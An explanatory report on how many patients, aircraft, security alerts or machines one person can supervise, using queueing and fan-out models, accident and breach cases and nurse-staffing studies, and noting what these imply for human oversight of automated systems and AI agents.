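# How many patients, aircraft or security alerts one person can supervise, and what this shows for automated systems

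## The three jobs and what their ratios count

A hospital decides how many patients to give each nurse. An air traffic control centre decides how many aircraft a controller can have on the radar screen before a supervisor or traffic manager should step in. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alerts from an organisation's security software, decides how many alerts to expect each analyst to get through. Companies that run self-driving vehicles, drones or AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction at each step) have to make the same decision about the people who supervise those machines. The supervisory ratio is the number of patients, aircraft, alerts or machines per person.

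The ratios in the three older professions are hard to compare because the jobs differ in what a person supervises, how long each patient, aircraft or alert stays with them, and how much of the work is watching.

### The ward nurse

A nurse begins a shift by taking over patients from the nurse who is leaving. During the shift, the nurse gives medication, follows doctors' instructions, takes blood samples, handles admissions and discharges, and helps patients who can't reach the toilet alone. While doing all this, the nurse has to notice when a patient is getting worse, from a change in pulse or breathing or from how the patient looks. The nurse then checks the patient again, does what a nurse may do without a doctor, and calls a doctor for the rest.

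For *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026) timed 48 whole shifts on three general medicine wards in Singapore, where one nurse typically has four or five patients. On the day shift, registered nurses spent an average of 88 minutes handling medication, 46 minutes talking with patients and 46 minutes on procedures and assessments. They spent longer on records (117 minutes typing and 104 reading) and on talking face to face with colleagues (134 minutes). "Observing patients" took 6 of the 834 minutes of recorded tasks on the day shift and 41 of 705 at night.

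Those 6 minutes almost certainly understate how much a nurse notices, because they count only observation done as a separate task. A nurse giving a patient a tablet can also see that the patient is short of breath. But the figure does show that a nursing ratio doesn't measure only watching. Nurses spend most of the shift on physical care, paperwork and coordination, so a hospital would still need most of its nurses even if they no longer had to watch patients.

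Even time at the bedside is a minority of the shift. *How much time do nurses have for patients?* (Westbrook, Duffield and colleagues, 2011) put it at 37% in an Australian teaching hospital. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* (Biyik, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) found that direct care took 23% to 27% of working time on two Turkish wards. The Singapore figure for registered nurses by day was 30%. The differences between these figures mean little because the studies define direct care differently. For example, the Turkish study counts preparing medicines as indirect care, while the Singapore one counts all medication handling as direct. The work is also very broken up. Westbrook and colleagues recorded 72.3 tasks an hour, or one every 50 seconds. In *The Road to Developing Standard Time for Efficient Nursing Care*, observers counted 60 interruptions in an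 eight-hour morning shift, which took up 73 minutes in all.

Workload intensity is the share of a person's time that tasks take up, or the task rate multiplied by the time per task. Someone who receives six requests an hour and spends five minutes on each has a workload intensity of 50%. Utilisation is the workload intensity that the person reaches over a period, from 0 to 100%. The two can differ when tasks overlap, as they did in the Singapore data. The day shift lasted 690 minutes, but the tasks, including a 64-minute break, added up to 834 minutes, or 121% of the shift. The nurses did two or more things at once for 209 of those minutes. If they never did more than two, they were occupied for about 625 minutes, and their utilisation was roughly 80% when the break is not counted as work.

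The harm from a miss is harder to trace on a ward than in the other two jobs, because the patients were already ill and a death can have several causes. A single late check seldom leaves evidence as plain as a wrecked aircraft or a stolen database. Biyik and colleagues cite research that found statistical associations, across many patients, between excessive nursing workload and higher mortality, hospital infections and medication errors.

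### The en route controller

An en route controller looks after aircraft between airports, inside a sector, which is the block of airspace for which one controller or small team is responsible. Aircraft arrive by handoff, in which a neighbouring controller passes the flight over and the crew calls in on the radio. The receiving controller or team is then responsible for the aircraft until it leaves the sector.

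The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* requires the radar controller to ensure separation, scan the radar display, give pilots instructions, keep the flight data current, and accept and initiate handoffs. Ensuring separation means keeping aircraft at least a fixed distance apart. *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a presentation from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, gives five nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally as a standard minimum under radar, or 1,000 feet vertically at the usual cruising levels. The controller therefore has to notice that two aircraft will come closer than this in time to turn one of them or change its height.

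The same FAA order states that one, two or three people may work a sector, and that the tasks remain the same however many share them. An aircraft count therefore applies to the sector and its team, and readers can convert it to a ratio per person only if they know how many people were working the sector at the time.

Seeing a conflict before it happens depends on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley set out the concept in 1995, and accident investigators still use it. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) applies it to the collision of a helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington on 29 January 2025. The controllers involved worked in an airport tower, where traffic is closer and lower than en route. One controller was handling both the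 helicopter position and the position for arriving and departing aircraft, and felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident. Traffic became manageable when one or two helicopters left, then grew again about 90 seconds before the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named several causes, including the tower team's loss of situation awareness under the high workload of the combined positions, the helicopter crew's failure to keep visual separation, and a system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing each other.

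The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 is closer to the en route job. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter, both under the control of the Zurich centre, hit each other at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people aboard died. The German accident bureau (BFU) found in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft would come too close. The controller told the Tupolev to descend too late to guarantee the required distance between them. The crew followed that instruction instead of their collision-avoidance system's command to climb. The impact came 50 seconds after the first automatic traffic warning in the Boeing.

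For years, Zurich's management had tolerated one controller working while the other rested at night, when traffic was low. So the accident happened at a time when the number of aircraft would have caused little concern. The BFU faulted the staffing of the open workstations and inconsistent rules on when pilots should follow the on-board system.

### The first-line security analyst

In a SOC, software watches the network, so analysts do not monitor it the way a controller monitors a screen. Programs on laptops, servers and network equipment raise an alert whenever activity matches a detection rule, and a central system collects the alerts in a queue. First-line analysts triage them, quickly deciding whether each alert can be closed or needs investigation. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), this stage absorbs most of the alert volume. Alerts that first-line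 analysts do not close go to more senior analysts.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork at a large university, during which two researchers took regular shifts as first-line analysts. A typical alert contains an outside internet address. The analyst looks up that address in several reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, finds out which device held that machine's address at the time, and then finds the device's owner. None of these systems connects to the others. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of it making judgments.

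Most of these alerts are false alarms (security staff call them "false positives"), meaning that nothing has happened that needs action. Some look suspicious to anyone without local knowledge. Analysts at the university repeatedly closed alerts about a tunnelling service, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet, because students there run their own devices and such tunnels are ordinary. False alarms are also partly the result of a deliberate choice. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), organisations use broad detection rules to miss fewer threats, but analysts have limited capacity to review the resulting alerts.

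A miss in this job can be an alert that someone wrongly closes, or one that nobody reaches in time. The second happened at Capita, a British outsourcing company, in March 2023. An employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file, and within 10 minutes the security software raised a high-priority alert. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but the SOC isolated the laptop only after 58 hours. The attacker had gained an administrator's account in little more than four hours, and went on to copy nearly a terabyte of data about 6.6 million people. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £14 million (ICO, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025).

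The ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* reports that the SOC had one analyst per shift when the delay occurred. In every month from November 2022 onwards, the SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts. The regulator concluded that a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have contained the attack to a single device.

### Items held and items processed

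A nurse has five patients at the same time, and a controller has a dozen aircraft. An analyst usually has only one or a few alerts open while the rest wait. "Fifty alerts per analyst" therefore needs a time period, such as "per shift" or "per hour", which "five patients per nurse" does not.

Air traffic managers use both sorts of count. In ICAO's terms, an entry count is the number of aircraft that may enter a piece of airspace in a given period, normally an hour. An occupancy count is the number that may be inside it at once, normally measured over a minute. The average number inside equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, so if 40 aircraft enter each hour and each stays 12 minutes, an average of 8 are inside at once. The length of stay differs greatly between the jobs. Aircraft commonly cross a sector in minutes, while patients on the Singapore wards stayed about five days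 on average (5,559 bed-days over 1,044 discharges), so a nurse may well have the same patients at the end of a shift as at the start.

Overload also affects alerts differently from aircraft and patients. Aircraft keep flying and patients remain ill while the person supervising them attends to others, so when there are too many, some get less attention than they need at that moment. Excess alerts wait in a queue. The analyst can still investigate each one properly, and most of those waiting are harmless, but the analyst does not know which ones, and at Capita the wait caused the damage.

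### How much of the work is supervision

The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term supervisory control for directing a process that partly runs itself. The person sets the process's goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of human oversight of AI on monitoring and intervening, and separates two aims that place different demands on a person. One is to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The other is to detect errors in a system that is still running and decide whether to override it, which requires that the person be able to recognize the errors.

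The controller's job is the closest of the three to supervisory control, except that aircraft have pilots who can question an instruction or report a problem. The nurse carries out much of the process by hand. The analyst works by management by exception, which means acting only when the system requests help or raises a flag. Nurses also do some of this when they answer call bells, though registered nurses in Singapore spent only about a minute of a day shift answering them, excluding the help the patient then needed, which was recorded under other headings.

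Management by exception lets one person cover far more, since anything that raises no flag takes none of their time. But they then depend on the flags to find problems. An attack that matches no detection rule never enters the analyst's queue, whereas a nurse can notice something wrong with a patient who has not rung the call bell.

### A legal minimum, a planning threshold and a measured limit

People quote staffing figures from these professions as if they all stated how much a human being can handle. Few of them do.

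A legal staffing minimum is a rule that an employer must obey, such as California's requirement of at least one nurse for every five patients on a general medical or surgical ward. A planning threshold triggers a warning or a review. The US Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), for example, is the forecast aircraft count at which traffic managers are warned that a sector may become overloaded. A measured limit comes from an experiment in which performance drops as the load rises. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight at a time, and found significantly worse performance at 16.

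A legal minimum results from a political process, and a hospital that meets it may still have too few nurses for that day's patients. A planning threshold changes with conditions. In ICAO's account of the American method, traffic managers adjust the value in bad weather or when equipment fails, then return it to the baseline. Even a measured limit holds only for the task, the screen and the people in the experiment, and redirecting missiles is quite different from caring for patients.

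The ICO acknowledged that no standard or guidance for security operations sets precise response times for each category of alert, and it judged Capita under a general duty to take appropriate security measures. Capita objected that its one-hour target was internal and deliberately ambitious, not a legal or contractual obligation. The ICO replied that it could consider a company's own targets and common industry practice, and it compared Capita's target with those of 16 other security services. Their targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

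## How time per task sets the number one person can handle

An organisation with no law or experiment to go by can still estimate how many patients, aircraft or machines one person can supervise. It works out what share of a person's time each one takes, decides what share the work may fill in total, and divides the second figure by the first.

### The time budget

For air traffic controllers, Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, write workload intensity, G, as a sum over the different types of task:

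G = λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃ + …

Each λ is the rate at which one type of task comes up, and each τ is the time that type takes. Some tasks come up however many items a person has, such as arranging a display or talking to a supervisor. The others come with the items, so G rises with each one the person takes on. Capacity is the number of items at which G reaches a set limit. If every item brings the same amount of work, then

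capacity = (limit − background work) ÷ work per item

Suppose someone supervises machines that each need a one-minute check four times an hour. Each machine also develops a problem every six hours on average, which takes 12 minutes to fix. Checks take four minutes an hour and fixing problems takes an average of two, so each machine uses 10% of the person's time. Background work takes another 10%. If the person can be busy for at most 80% of the time, they can handle seven machines. If the limit is 70%, they can handle six, and with no spare time they can handle nine.

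Capacity depends quite heavily on the task times. If a problem took 24 minutes to fix instead of 12, capacity at the 80% limit would fall from seven machines to five. If a better screen halved the length of the checks, capacity would rise to ten.

The US rule for setting aircraft thresholds is a one-task version of this calculation, allowing 36 seconds of work per aircraft. For alerts, the result is a rate of 4.8 an hour if an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, has no background work and is busy at most 80% of the time.

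### Why the limit lies below 100%

The person with nine machines would be busy for the whole hour only if each task came up just as the last one ended. Real tasks bunch together. The person can't save the idle minutes in a lull for later, and when three tasks come up at once, two of them have to wait.

Queueing theory gives the length of the wait. In the simplest model, one person handles tasks in the order they arrive. Tasks arrive at random and independently of each other, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few long ones. S is the average task time, U is the utilisation, and T is the average time from a task's arrival to its completion.

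A new task finds some number of tasks already there, L on average. Each of them will take another S on average, and with this distribution that is true even of the one the person has already started. The new task then needs S for itself, so T = (L + 1) × S. As with aircraft in a sector, L = arrival rate × T, and the arrival rate multiplied by S is the utilisation. Putting these together gives T = S + U × T, or

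T = S ÷ (1 − U)

*Elementary Queuing Analysis* (Bestavros, 2003), a set of lecture notes for a computing course, derives the same result from the probability of each possible number of tasks being in the system. The table shows this result for someone who takes six minutes per task.

| Tasks per hour | Utilisation | Average time to completion | As a multiple of task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 2 |
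| 7 | 70% | 20 minutes | 3.3 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 10 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 20 |

Going from eight tasks an hour to nine adds an eighth to the work but doubles the average time from a task's arrival to its completion. At ten an hour, the backlog has no stable average and tends to keep growing. In this model, about one task in 20 takes more than three times the average, which at eight an hour (80% utilisation) means more than an hour and a half for a six-minute job.

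Waits are shorter when tasks arrive more regularly than at random, and longer when they arrive in bursts. Nurses and analysts also don't take work strictly in order of arrival. Handling urgent tasks first shortens the wait for those tasks but lengthens it for routine ones.

The wait rises smoothly as utilisation approaches 100%, with no sudden jump at 80%, so the right limit depends on how long a task can safely wait. If six-minute tasks must be finished within 30 minutes on average, utilisation can't go above 80%. For an average of 12 minutes, the limit is 50%. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, applies this reasoning to agents that refer decisions to people. Oversight stops working once the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action, which can happen well before the reviewers are busy all the time.

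Welch and colleagues take their 80% limit from earlier simulations by Schmidt, in which controllers reported at 80% that the sector had reached its maximum load. They note that others put the limit closer to 70%. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation, including the missile experiment by Cummings and Guerlain.

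These figures are useful but approximate. Schmidt's 80% is the load at which controllers felt they had enough work, and they may start making mistakes at a different load. Welch and colleagues' model reproduces the peak traffic seen in real sectors, but they adjusted some of its task times to get that match, so it is not an independent test of the 80%.

### Fan-out

Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah applied similar arithmetic to robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. This is the neglect time. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can run effectively:

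fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can use those nine minutes to give a minute each to nine other robots. One person can therefore handle ten robots in total.

Each of these robots takes one minute in ten of the operator's time, a workload intensity of 10%. Fan-out is the number of robots the time budget allows when the limit is 100% and there is no background work. If the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time, they can supervise seven robots.

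The figure of ten also requires the robots to take turns needing help, so that no two need it at once. Suppose instead that they stop at random times and need varying amounts of help, with the same averages of nine minutes running and one minute of help. By the standard queueing formula for a fixed group of machines, the operator is then busy 83% of the time. Each robot waits an average of about two minutes for help, and an average of 7.5 robots are running unattended, compared with nine if they took turns. Unlike a backlog of alerts, this backlog can't grow without limit, because a stopped robot makes no new requests.

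In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo model an operator who always returns to a robot exactly when its performance falls to the threshold, an assumption they call a severe limitation. When they relaxed this assumption in a computer simulation, the team of robots did best with the operator at half capacity, even though this meant running half as many robots. The operator could use the spare time to attend to robots before their performance fell that far. The 50% figure depends on the simulation's settings, but the result is a reason to doubt that one person should run as many robots as possible.

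Olsen and Wood tested a close variant of the formula in *Fan-out* (2004), with people steering simulated robots through mazes. Robots with better navigation raised the average number active at once from 1.5 to 5.1. The interaction time calculated from the formula stayed about the same, as it should have, because the controls were identical. The formula worked less well when robots needed attention almost continuously and the operator could barely keep one going.

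### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

Fan-out leaves out the delay between a machine needing help and getting it. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second drone in trouble has to wait for the first. A drone also waits when the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, which they class as a loss of situation awareness. They add both waits to the formula:

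fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The interaction time also already includes the time the operator takes to work out what has happened and decide what to do, while the drone remains in trouble. For the robot with nine minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction time, a one-minute wait cuts the fan-out from 10 to 5.5.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most were military officers or in officer training, and none had flown real drones on operations. The drones followed planned routes. The operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, and also answered questions from a simulated commander. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13.

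Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

- a table of times and targets;
- the same information as a timeline;
- the timeline with coming busy periods highlighted and changes to the schedule recommended;
- management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The operator still had to see that each drone reached the right target on time.

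Problems that nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator dealt with the problem. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the automation. The 36% fall was under management by exception, which should have removed most of the queueing.

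More help from the computer didn't always reduce the waits. People who received recommendations became absorbed in smoothing out upcoming busy periods and missed problems that had already arisen. Late in the session, they had several difficult problems to solve at once.

The percentages come from putting the same data into two formulas. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not find the number at which performance drops. Cummings and Mitchell also warn that the small sample limits how far the results apply elsewhere.

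The formula probably gives too low a number when drones queue, because it counts a drone's time in the queue as lost to the operator, who is in fact helping another drone. For the ten robots that stop at random, it gives a fan-out of four, although 7.5 of them are running on average. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, and the teams did best with between four and six. The formula with waiting times gave similar predictions whichever team size supplied the data, but they were too low, perhaps partly because of how it counts time in queues.

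### Where the assumptions fail

The basic form of these calculations assumes that items are independent, task times are fixed and known, people don't tire, and switching between items takes no time.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calls robots independent if one can't do another's job and one's performance doesn't depend on another's. Aircraft in a sector are not independent in this sense, because any two of them can come into conflict. Ten aircraft make 45 possible pairs, and 20 make 190. Welch and colleagues therefore model conflict work as growing roughly with the square of the number of aircraft. With their values for a typical sector, going from 8 aircraft to 16 raises conflict work from about 10% of the controller's time to 38%, and total work from 35% to 79%. Scaling up the work measured at 8 aircraft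 in proportion would therefore overestimate how many aircraft a controller can handle.

Task times are hard to determine because people change how they work when they have more to do. In Crandall and Cummings' experiment, people with only a few robots kept correcting the robots' routes, which made the neglect times short. With more robots, they tended to leave each one alone until it reached its goal. The original fan-out formula therefore predicted a higher capacity the more robots a person had, so a planner relying on a trial with two robots would have set the number too low.

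With AI systems, both the time per task and the task rate can change. *Queue & AI* (2026) models AI-assisted work in which a person checks each draft, but a task can come back later if the person misses an error. The time per task then has to include some of that rework. The rate at which AI agents ask for help can also vary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can find missing information itself, even after asking a person for it.

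The time budget leaves out fatigue, so it gives a person the same capacity in the tenth hour of a shift as in the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, and finds that having that person check more of an AI agent's actions can make the outcome less safe.

A person needs time to get back into a task after doing something else. Psychologists who study interruptions call this time the resumption lag, a term that *Team Task Switching* (2016) uses in discussing people who move between tasks. According to Crandall and colleagues, a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up, so the operator has to return to it earlier.

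If catching up takes half a minute, the fan-out of the nine-minute robot falls from 10 to 7. The loss is greatest for people with many short tasks, because half a minute adds 50% to a one-minute check but only about 4% to a 12-minute repair. Timing each task separately, with someone who is doing nothing else, will miss this extra time.

Olsen and Goodrich split an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They thought understanding the situation was probably the biggest limit on how many robots one person could handle, however capable the robots were. Designers can reduce this effort by displaying what the operator would otherwise have to remember, such as what lies behind a robot whose camera faces forward.

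Software can also choose which robot the operator should help next. This saves time, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that the operator might then take longer to understand the situation, because they don't know why the software picked that robot. *Task switching and single vs multiple alarms*, which treats the operator as the server in a queue of robots waiting for help, provides some support for this. In two experiments, people did worse than predicted when the system directed their attention, possibly because they had not chosen to switch.

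Cummings and Mitchell could not separately measure how long an operator takes to understand a drone's situation after switching to it. Their software recorded when the operator began working on a drone but could not detect when the operator had understood the situation, so the 82 seconds they measured for dealing with a problem includes this time.

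## How many patients a nurse can care for

Most government limits on the number of patients per nurse came from negotiation and expert judgement, and none were calculated from a time budget. Researchers have since found that patients are more likely to die where each nurse has more patients, typically by 7% to 12% for each extra patient. No study has found a threshold at which care changes from safe to unsafe.

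### The ratios in force

In 2004, California became the first US state with nurse-to-patient ratios for whole hospitals. The legislature told the state health department to set the ratios for each type of ward. Linda Aiken, a nursing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the history in *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, an article published by AFT, a union that represents nurses. The limit on medical and surgical wards, where most adult inpatients stay, began at six patients per nurse and fell to five over 18 months. Limits for some other wards tightened in 2008.

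Oregon passed its law in 2023. The state's hospital association opposed the bill at first but supported it after lawmakers made it more flexible, including for rural hospitals (Public News Service, 2023). The limit on medical and surgical wards was five patients per nurse from June 2024 and has been four since 1 June 2026.

The table gives the most patients one nurse may have. The Oregon figures come from the Oregon Legislature's *HB 3294* (2025), which amended the law. The California figures come from Aiken's article, a union's list (UNAC/UHCP's *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*) and a notice from the state health department (CDPH's *AFL 07 26*).

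| Type of ward | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Operating room | 1 | 1 |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2 |
| Step-down (between intensive care and an ordinary ward) | 3 | 3 |
| Telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) | 4 | 4 |
| Children's | 4 | 4 |
| Emergency, except trauma | 4 (2 for critical cases) | 4 on average, 5 at most |
| Medical and surgical | 5 | 4 |

California's regulation *R-37-01* (2003) counts any licensed nurse. Up to half can be licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. Oregon counts registered nurses, but a ward can replace up to half of them with other clinical staff, only as part of a new model of care that the hospital's staffing committee has approved.

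Queensland brought in ratios for medical and surgical wards in certain public hospitals in 2016. According to Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios*, they remain mandatory under the state's health legislation, and the government extended ratios to acute mental health wards in 2019. The medical and surgical ratio is one nurse to four patients in the morning and afternoon and one to seven at night. This is an average, so one nurse can have five patients while another has three. After an agreement with the nurses' union in 2023, British Columbia set its ratios through government policy, with one nurse to four patients on general medical and surgical wards.

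Surgical patients in Portland are unlikely to need a quarter more nursing than those in Sacramento. The difference between four and five patients per nurse reflects what each state's hospitals, unions and legislators would accept. Aiken supports ratio laws, but she writes that no research justifies different ratios on many of the specialty wards that bills list separately.

Oregon's limit of four is still contested. In 2026 the state's hospitals backed a bill that, as introduced, would have returned the limit to five (LegiScan's *OR HB4074* (2026)). An amendment described in the Oregon Legislature's *HB 4074 -1, -2 STAFF MEASURE SUMMARY* would have kept the limit at four but delayed the ratios until July 2027. The bill did not pass, according to *2026 Short Session* (2026), an update from Asante, a hospital group that supported the bill.

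The Oregon law also allows a ward to depart from its staffing plan up to six times in any 30 days, for up to 12 hours each time. Beyond that, a first violation brings a warning, and fines rise from $1,750 to $5,000 for repeated violations of the same provision within four years. A committee of nurses and managers can adopt a stricter plan for a ward, and a hospital that violates that plan breaks the law even if it meets the statutory ratio.

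By late June 2026 the state had fined Oregon Health & Science University more than $1.5 million, with hundreds of notices pending, according to Willamette Week's *OHSU Fined Over $1.5 Million for Oregon Staffing Law Violations* (2026). A rival hospital group complained that the state was punishing hospitals that met the law's requirements. The nurses' union answered that hospitals could avoid the fines by agreeing on plans with their staff and following them. In California, hospitals that break the ratios face fines of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, according to the California Hospital Association (2025). The association was describing draft rules that would extend the ratios to psychiatric hospitals, requiring one nurse for every six adults.

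### What happened when Queensland set a ratio

The best evidence on a ratio law comes from *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021). The study compared the 27 Queensland hospitals that had to meet the ratios with 28 that treated similar patients but did not have to meet them. The data covered 231,902 medical and surgical patients in the year before the law took effect in July 2016 and 257,253 in 2018. Death records showed who had died within 30 days, and surveys of nurses showed how many patients each nurse had.

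The main results are odds ratios. The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. Few patients die, so an odds ratio of 0.89 means roughly 11% fewer deaths among the same number of patients.

| Change from before the law to 2018 | Hospitals with ratios | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.17) |
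| Odds of readmission within 7 days | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 1.06 (1.01 to 1.12) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well. Deaths fell in the hospitals with ratios, while in the others they may have risen slightly or not changed. Patients' stays shortened in both groups, by about 5% more in the hospitals with ratios.

Staffing also improved, mostly in the hospitals with ratios. Of the 36 hospitals with reliable staffing figures, 30 had more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the law and 21 did afterwards. Where nurses had one fewer patient each, the odds of death fell by 7% (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.86 to 0.99). *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides on the study, estimates that the hospitals with ratios avoided 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in hospital. Shorter stays and fewer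 readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

It is less certain how much of this the law caused. The comparison group helps a good deal, because a mild flu season or a new treatment would have affected both groups of hospitals. The data on deaths come from official records, so they do not depend on nurses' opinions. But the government chose which hospitals had to meet the ratios, and those hospitals may already have been improving faster than the others. One measurement before the law and one after it are not enough to check this.

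The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Dividing 0.89 by 1.07 gives 0.83, so the odds of death were about 17% lower than if the hospitals with ratios had followed the same trend as the others. If one fewer patient per nurse cuts the odds by 7%, a 17% cut would take about two and a half fewer. *Case for hospital nurse-to-patient ratio legislation in Queensland, Australia, hospitals* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2020) found that Queensland's public hospitals averaged 5.52 patients per nurse before the law. Two and a half fewer would leave about three, well below what the law required even during the day.

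So staffing probably explains only part of the gap, and the rest is due to chance or some other difference between the hospitals. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that the true gap could be nearer 7%, in which case one fewer patient per nurse would account for all of it.

The staffing figures are the weakest part of the data. Only 32% of nurses answered the first survey and 27% the second, and 19 of the 55 hospitals had too few replies to give a reliable figure. The law very likely improved staffing and probably saved lives, but the estimate of 145 lives saved is rough.

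### Comparing a ward with itself

Most research on nurse staffing compares hospitals at one point in time. A hospital with more nurses may also have more doctors, newer equipment or healthier patients, and any of these could explain a lower death rate. Dall'Ora, Rubbo and colleagues (2023), in *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, reviewed 12 studies that counted staff from more than one profession, and found lower mortality in hospitals with more doctors as well as in those with more registered nurses. A study that leaves out doctors can therefore overstate the effect of nurses.

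Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using daily rosters to compare a ward's thinly staffed days with its better staffed ones. Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, did this for 626,313 admissions to 185 wards and other adult units in four English hospital trusts between 2015 and 2020. For each ward and each day, they divided the hours that nurses worked by the number of patients, and called the day understaffed if the result was below that ward's average. They then counted how many of each patient's first five days were understaffed.

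The study followed patients for 30 days from admission. The hazard of death, which is the risk of dying at a given moment for someone still alive, rose by 8% (interval 7% to 9%) with each day of too few registered nurses and by 7% with each day of too few nursing support workers. If the 8% increase compounds, as it does in the model, a patient whose first five days were all short of registered nurses had a hazard about 46% higher than a patient who had no such days.

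This design removes lasting differences between hospitals but not day-to-day differences. When a ward fills up, nursing hours per patient fall, and doctors and scanners may also be in short supply. The result barely changed when Saville and colleagues accounted for season and weekends.

Their figure for length of stay is harder to believe. Patients whose early days were all understaffed stayed 69% longer, although the average shortfall was only about 17%. Something other than nursing probably explains some of that difference. This matters because better staffing pays for itself only if the savings from shorter stays are real. Without counting those savings, Saville and colleagues estimated that ending understaffing would cost £2,685 per year of healthy life gained. That is cheap by the standards of the National Health Service, where £10,000 already counts as exceptional value.

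*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals. The researchers counted a patient as understaffed if nursing hours over the stay averaged less than the ward's median for the year. They then matched each understaffed patient with an adequately staffed one who had been about equally likely to be understaffed, judging by age, diagnosis, severity of illness and other details.

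Among 28,846 such pairs, 905 understaffed patients died in hospital, compared with 807 of the others, which is 12% more deaths, or about three extra per thousand patients. A regression model that adjusted for the same kinds of differences gave a larger figure, 22% higher odds of death (interval 11% to 34%). The link between understaffing and more deaths is therefore fairly secure, but its estimated size depends on the method.

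Morioka and colleagues also analysed day and night separately. Understaffing between nine and five was associated with 20% higher odds of death. Understaffing in the evening and night was associated with 4% higher odds, an increase that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that nurses on a well-staffed day shift catch deterioration early, and that discharge planning happens mostly by day. These results fit Queensland's decision to allow more patients per nurse at night, but they don't show that seven patients per nurse is safe. The interval for the evening and night estimate extends to 15% higher odds. The Japanese wards also averaged about nine patients per nurse over those hours, and the study compared each ward only with its own usual staffing level, so it can't show how seven compares with a lower number.

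Both roster studies compare each ward with its own median staffing, so neither measures an absolute limit. About half of a ward's days will fall below its median however many nurses it employs. In the Japanese study, the labels only loosely match actual staffing. A quarter of the "adequately staffed" patients received 4.13 hours of nursing a day or less, while a quarter of the "understaffed" ones received 4.28 hours or more. Morioka and colleagues warn that using the median may make chronically low staffing look normal.

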